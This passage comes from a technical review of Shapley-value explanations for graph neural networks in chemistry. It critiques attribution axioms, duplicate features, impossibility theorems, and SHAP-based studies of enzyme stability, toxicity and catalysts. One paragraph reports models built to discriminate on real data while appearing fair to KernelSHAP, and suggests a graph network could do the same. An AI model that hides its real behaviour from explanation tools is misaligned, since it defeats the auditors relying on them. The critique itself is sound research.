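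*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this kind of disagreement cannot be eliminated in general when features carry overlapping information. Suppose two equally accurate networks rely on different features, one on a and the other on b. A faithful ranking must put a first for one network and b first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can meet both requirements only by leaving a and b unranked, which makes it incomplete. A chemist can apply this by training several networks and treating two groups as tied if their order differs between networks.

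Scores also provide little information about how a network works inside, because two networks that give the same output for every coalition have the same Shapley values, however different their internal calculations are. In the pharmacophore study, the third network needed only about one bond, on average, to classify an active compound correctly, while the first needed 2.8. This difference does not establish that the third network works by detecting a single decisive bond.

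But its average output on the random graphs that EdgeSHAPer uses for comparison was 0.80, compared with 0.45 for the first network. It tended to predict "active" even without the molecule's real bonds, and the study suggests that it may be biased. A version trained without any edges still had an AUC of 0.97, probably because the way it groups atoms contains information about how they are connected. Bond scores can't account for that information.

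### Credit, deletion and choosing what to keep

If a model outputs 1 when at least one of nodes a and b is present, and 0 otherwise, each node has a Shapley value of 0.5. Deleting only one of them doesn't change the output, as with the two nitro groups in the discussion of Fidelity+. The smallest explanation that preserves the output contains just one of the two nodes, and it can be either.

So a share of the credit, the effect of a deletion and the choice of what to keep are three different things. They can even lead to different rankings. Suppose that having a or b is worth 0.6 instead of 1, and that a third node, c, always adds 0.25:

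| Node | Shapley value | Fall in output when deleted alone |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | 0 |
| b | 0.3 | 0 |
| c | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Node c has the lowest Shapley value, but it is the only node whose deletion changes the output. Keeping only a and b, the two highest-ranked nodes, lowers the output from the full prediction of 0.85 to 0.6. Keeping c and either a or b leaves it at 0.85.

The Shapley values are still useful here because they show that the network can use both a and b, which deleting one node at a time would miss. But a chemist can't use them to decide which atom to replace, and satisfying the axioms doesn't make them the right way to select a subset.

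*Explaining by Removing* (2020) compares methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input. It points out that the Shapley axioms don't apply directly to methods that select a set of parts, because those methods don't divide up a total. The paper finds similar properties for selection methods, but these properties don't single out one method as the Shapley axioms do.

Choosing features for a model across a whole dataset uses yet another game. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) defines its payoff as how well the model fits the data when it uses a given set of features. A feature can score highly in this game and still have no effect on a particular prediction. It can also score low despite having a large effect on one prediction, if it pushes that prediction in the wrong direction.

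In practice, Shapley scores for single predictions can work for choosing which edges of a graph to keep. Akkas and Azad deleted most of Cora's edges, using averages of such scores to choose them, with little loss of accuracy. This is experimental evidence only for the graphs and networks they tested, and the method can still keep several edges that carry the same information.

### Duplicates and irrelevant parts

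*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) shows that adding a duplicate can change every score. Suppose a network needs both node a and node b to output 1, so each scores 0.5. If we add a node c that carries the same information as b, the network needs a and either b or c. The score of a rises to 0.667, and b and c get 0.167 each. Together, b and c now receive a third of the credit, down from the half that b received alone, although the prediction is the same.

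The same criticism applies to graphs. It arises in TopoSHAP, for example, when an atom and the ring that contains it both supply the same feature. Kumar and colleagues discuss one proposed remedy, which counts only the orders in which causes join before their effects. If c is computed from b, c then always joins after b and scores 0. But the scores now also depend on the user's causal assumptions, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation.

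*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that Shapley values are unreliable for selecting features because irrelevant variables can have nonzero values. This criticism mostly doesn't carry over to explanations of GNN predictions. For a single prediction, a feature that the model ignores can get credit if the value function estimates missing features from those present, because the ignored feature may help estimate one that the model uses.

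Most graph methods delete absent parts or replace them with fixed values, whatever else is present, so a part that the network ignores scores zero. The exception is a method that, like CReM, chooses realistic replacements to suit the remaining atoms. An atom that the network ignores could then get a nonzero score because it could affect which replacements the method chooses.

Kumar and colleagues point out that fixed replacements have their own drawback, because the model has to run on unfamiliar inputs. They cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminate illegally on real data but behave differently on the altered inputs KernelSHAP uses, which makes the explanations look fair. Someone could probably do the same with a graph network, since it can easily distinguish a molecule in several pieces from a whole one.

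*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines irrelevance more strictly. A feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no set of features that guarantees the prediction and contains nothing unnecessary. The paper proves that for functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, an irrelevant feature can have a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that a relevant feature can score zero.

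Both problems can occur on a graph. Suppose a network outputs 1 whenever node a is present, 0.5 if only node b is present, and 0 if neither is. Node a alone guarantees an output of 1, so b is irrelevant in this sense, but a scores 0.75 and b scores 0.25. The opposite problem occurs in the GNNShap example, where the arc that carried every message to the target scored zero.

One reply is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) discusses this reply and questions whether the scores could have any meaning that would not mislead people. This objection goes too far, because b's score of 0.25 correctly reflects that the network would use b if a were missing. But a coloured map of the molecule doesn't show this, and many readers would assume that the actual prediction depends on b.

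### Predicting the effect of a small change

Some users want to know what would happen if they changed a feature slightly, such as the chlorine level at one point in a water network. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that users can't, in general, work this out from SHAP scores.

Even with only one feature, a Shapley score doesn't show whether a slight increase in that feature would raise or lower the output. Suppose the network outputs 0 when the feature is at its baseline of 0, and 1 when it is at its actual value of 1. The score is 1 regardless of what the network outputs at any other value.

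The theorem extends this to any number of features. For any score and any pattern of behaviour near the actual input, some reasonably simple network has both. Without further assumptions about the network, someone who sees only the scores can't be sure of predicting better than chance whether increasing the feature will raise the output. The theorem covers every method that scores each feature separately when features don't interact, and whose scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. This includes Integrated Gradients.

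This result covers the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to interpret. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables and images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores indicated which way the output changed and whether it was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing. Simpler methods based on the network's behaviour near the input did better on some of the tables, but no better on the images.

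On graphs, the theorem applies to node features that vary continuously, such as a concentration or a price. It assumes each feature can take more than a few values, so it doesn't directly cover nodes and edges that are only present or absent. But a similar problem arises for them, because nodes with the same score can have very different effects when deleted.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model on the relevant inputs. This is often easy with a graph. To learn how replacing a particular carbon with a nitrogen would change the prediction, a chemist can make that change and run the network once. Shapley values are more useful for choosing which of many possible changes to try first.

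### How people use the scores

Kumar and colleagues also doubt that the scores help people judge a model. They cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP shows but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Another study found no evidence that SHAP helped people tell whether predictions were correct. At one company, researchers observed managers deciding that a model was useful because its most important features matched their intuitions.

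These studies concern model explanations in general, but the last one describes a risk that is easy to see in chemistry. A trained chemist can find a familiar group in almost any molecule coloured by Shapley scores, and may then trust the model more than the evidence justifies.

### Counting bonds that score above 0.2

Du, Long and colleagues (2023), in *CMMS-GCL*, trained a network to predict whether human liver enzymes leave a molecule intact. They ran EdgeSHAPer on 383 stable and 202 unstable test molecules, counted the bonds that scored above 0.2, and listed the ten chemical groups that occurred most often among them. Phenyl rings were the most common group for stability, making up 17.9% of the high-scoring cases.

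Phenyl rings are very common in drug-like molecules, so their bonds would often appear among the high-scoring ones even if the rings had no special effect. If they contained a quarter of all bonds, we would expect them to supply about a quarter of the high scores by chance. Dividing the number of high-scoring bonds in each group by the group's total number of bonds would correct for this.

The meaning of the 0.2 cut-off isn't clear either. Du and colleagues call the network's output a probability, but then apply a function to it that converts log-odds into probabilities. A value of 0.2 is large if the output is a probability, which can't exceed 1, but if the output is in log-odds, 0.2 raises an even chance only to 55%.

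The network also takes as input a text string that describes all the molecule's bonds. If EdgeSHAPer removes bonds from the graph but leaves the string unchanged, the bonds get no credit for the information the network gets from the string.

Du and colleagues checked the bond scores against the chemistry literature, which was their only check outside the model. They report good agreement, except for trifluorobenzene, and suggest that statistical error may explain the mismatch. If agreement counts as confirmation and disagreement as statistical error, this comparison can't show that the scores are wrong. Primary amines appear on both the stability and instability lists, making up 0.9% and 3.4% of the high-scoring cases, respectively. That may be correct, since an amine's effect can depend on the rest of the molecule, but a chemist can't tell from the lists when to add one.

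Seomun and Yoo used the same explanation method on a different network and dataset. They found that amides tended to make molecules more stable, whereas Du and colleagues had listed amides among the groups that make molecules less stable. Both could cite chemistry to support their result, since enzymes can split amides with water, but amides can also resist oxidation, which was the main process in Seomun and Yoo's data. Because the literature can explain either sign, agreement with it is weak evidence for either result.

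Seomun and Yoo are more cautious. They say that their scores do not establish causes and that chemists should treat the patterns as hypotheses to test in experiments. They also tested the network's predictions, but not its bond scores, on 906 compounds from another database.

*GraphADT* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same cut-off to predictions of skin toxicity for 133 compounds tested on rabbits and 132 tested on rats. All of the compounds were toxic, so the analysis can't show whether the same groups also score highly in harmless ones. The percentages for the ten groups on the rabbit list add up to 138.5%, so either the groups overlap or the percentages are not shares of one total. The main text doesn't compare the bond scores with anything outside the model.

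### Atom scores for catalysts

Aguilar-Bejarano and colleagues could compare their scores with better evidence, because chemists had already measured how selective the catalysts were. They looked at six nearly identical ligands, the molecules attached to a catalyst's metal atom, and the order the network predicted matched the measured order. Methyl and tert-butyl groups had positive scores and raised the measured value, while a trifluoromethyl group had a negative score and lowered it. The scores for a ligand and its mirror image also agreed with an established model of how a ligand's shape affects the reaction.

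The scores for individual atoms are less certain. A methoxy group, which contains an oxygen and a carbon, also raised the measured value, but the network gave its oxygen a negative score. Aguilar-Bejarano and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the oxygen's pull on electrons through the bonds matters more than its ability to donate them to the ring. The measurement covers the whole group, so it can't confirm that the oxygen has a negative effect of its own.

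They also rescaled the scores to run from -1 to +1 before colouring the atoms. If they did this separately for each ligand, the strongest colour could represent a large effect in one ligand and a negligible effect in another. If they set the lowest score to -1 and the highest to +1, the signs could also change. For example, scores of 1, 2 and 3 would become -1, 0 and +1, so the atom that scored 1 would appear to lower the output when it actually raised it.

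The study tested the network's predictions on 36 ligands that were not in its training data, but chemists had already made all of them. Nobody made a new ligand to test an atom score. A direct test would be to make two new ligands, one by changing an atom with a high score and the other by changing an atom with a score near zero, and measure whether the first change has the larger effect.
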